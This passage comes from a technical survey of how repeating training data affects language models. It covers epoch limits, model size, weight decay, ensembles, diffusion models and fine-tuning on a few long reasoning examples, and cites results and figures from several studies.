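The measured critical number of epochs was about four or five for up to 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten for 300. Model size made hardly any difference when the number of tokens per parameter was the same. The critical number rises because additional text per parameter reduces the harm from repetition faster than it reduces the benefit of fresh text.

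*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with repeated tokens losing value as the amount of text per parameter grows. It infers this value from a fitted formula, while Chai and Xiong read it from measured loss curves. When they applied the formula method to their own runs, they found no consistent trend. Such formulas also assume that a repeated run can't end up worse than a single epoch on the same text, but about a quarter of the runs they could check ended up worse.

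### Larger models and fixed datasets

Whether larger models tolerate less repetition depends on what happens to the data as the model grows. Chai and Xiong tested three designs on web text:

| Held fixed | Model sizes (parameters) | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | The best number of epochs fell from 15.3 to 3.6 |
| 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | The best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 |
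| 20 training tokens per parameter, half of them from a subset repeated eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | The extra loss fell from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte |

The formula for z explains the differences. With a fixed corpus, a model with 16 times as many parameters has 16 times the z after the same number of epochs. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, N/U stays the same, and z changes only slightly because of how the parameters are counted. A larger model therefore needs fewer epochs to reach a given z only if it is trained on the same text.

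Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found a similar contrast when they repeated mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text and filled the rest of the training budget with fresh web text. With a fixed total number of tokens, larger models did best with fewer repetitions. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the best number of repetitions rose slightly with model size, but it depended much more on the type of text and was highest for mathematics, at around five.

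The two studies disagree about which texts can be repeated more. Li and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions was higher for types of text with a lower test loss. Chai and Xiong found that loss began to rise after fewer repetitions on more predictable sources. After 16 epochs, a small model's loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum on code but had not risen on books. But Chai and Xiong trained on one source at a time, whereas in Li and colleagues' study each repetition replaced some web text, so the model trained more on the subject it was tested on.

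The order of the repetitions matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated each part of the corpus several times before moving on to the next, test loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spaced the repetitions out. Yet the gap between the loss on old and new text almost disappeared, so a small gap does not guarantee a good model.

### Heavily repeated subsets

A corpus can also contain a small amount of text that appears many times. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data in which 90 percent of the tokens were fresh. The other 10 percent came from a set of documents repeated anywhere from a few times to thousands of times. They kept the amount of repeated text the same, so more repetitions meant fewer different documents.

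The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. The largest model fared worst with about 155 repetitions of 4.5 million tokens, when it did no better than a model trained entirely on fresh text with 67 percent of the computation. The smallest model fared worst with about 1,400 repetitions of 50,000 tokens. A likely explanation is that a tiny set takes little capacity to memorise, while a large set repeated a few times is close to fresh text. In between, the set is large enough to take up much of the model's capacity and repeated often enough to be worth memorising. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a linear regression model that lacked some of the relevant features, so the peak doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers.

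### Stronger weight decay

Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

Repeated tokens still reduce the third term, but they also increase the last one. The coefficient P measures how much repetition harms training under a given method. Increasing weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 percent.

Stronger weight decay makes a single epoch less effective, so it helps only when the data is repeated enough times. For 250 million unique tokens, the formula predicts that it starts to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Lovelace and colleagues tested strong and usual weight decay at 10¹⁹ operations, using the model size and number of epochs that were best for each setting according to the formula. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (lower is better), was 20.3 with strong weight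 decay and 23.1 with the usual amount.

A more detailed version of the formula predicts that large computing budgets are best used on bigger models and fewer epochs. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, it gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and the trained model had a perplexity of 17.7. The ordinary Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as fresh, gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, and that model's perplexity was 20.4. Chai and Xiong instead recommend increasing model size and epochs together until the loss stops improving. For 500 million tokens, they predict that this happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Their formula covers only models with at least 5 training tokens per parameter, and they used no weight decay, so it may miss further gains from much larger models.

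### Ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the number of epochs for each. They then tuned weight decay as well, which raised it from 0.1 to as much as 3.2. The loss now fell steadily with size, following

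loss ≈ 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. This matches the theory of ridge regression, in which a well-chosen penalty removes the peak of double descent.

They got a lower loss by training several models independently and averaging the models' scores for each possible next token. The table shows the lowest loss for each method. All the figures except the first are extrapolations to infinitely many parameters or models.

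| Method | Lowest loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 3.75 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay, one ever-larger model | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Ever more models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 | |
| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

A data efficiency of 5.17 means the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters achieved 3.75 without extrapolation.

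For squared error, the benefit of an ensemble has an exact formula. Let S be the average squared error of one model, and let T be the average product of two models' errors on the same input. The average of K models then has an error of

T + (S − T)/K

If S is 1 and T is 0.6, four models have an error of 0.7. Averaging cannot remove T, the part of the error that all the models share, which includes bias and the effects of the common training data. Yang and colleagues analysed a regression model with as many parameters as examples, where double descent peaks. During long training, S kept growing but T stayed bounded. Ensembles can therefore benefit from longer training than single models. Kim and colleagues likewise found that large ensembles did best when each member trained for more epochs with less weight decay. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with language models, four models beat a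 single model of twice the width by 0.16 nats per token with the same amount of computation.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model can learn from its output. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight models of 300 million parameters each and trained a new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained in the ordinary way.

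### Diffusion models on repeated text

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Diffusion language models instead learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, so each epoch gives them a different task on the same text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones when unique text was limited and training lasted for enough epochs. Adding noise to the autoregressive models helped them but did not close the gap.

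Later comparisons suggest that much of the advantage came from weak regularisation of the autoregressive models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained both kinds of model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, which is roughly a tie because the diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also attributes the data efficiency of diffusion models mainly to randomly removing tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match it with dropout and weight decay.

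Random masking gives some further improvement on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on both the original text and a version with some tokens masked. The improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but the method required extra computation.

In a much smaller test, using about 300,000 tokens of Shakespeare, Fraij and Dauncey (2025) found in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* that autoregressive and diffusion models both overfit. The autoregressive model reached its lowest test loss, 6.58 bits per token, after 18 epochs, and the diffusion model reached its lowest, 7.08, after 31. Large models of both kinds still had high test loss after 50 epochs, with no clear second descent.

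### Fine-tuning on a few long examples

Repetition can be far more useful in fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. Every run had 51,200 updates with one example each, so runs with fewer distinct examples repeated them more often. The table gives the average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions.

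| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Accuracy stopped improving once the models had memorised almost every token of their training examples, and the two Qwen models then got worse. In Olmo3-7B, the loss on held-out solutions rose substantially while test accuracy improved, so the model was overfitting as measured by loss but not by accuracy. The loss measures how well a model predicts the exact wording of someone else's solution, whereas accuracy depends only on the final answer.

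Part of the gain came from the model learning to complete its answers within the length limit. Olmo3-7B completed 24 percent of them after one epoch and about 89 percent after 32. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that the examples mainly taught the model how to set out its reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues think that repetition may bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but they leave the cause as an open problem.
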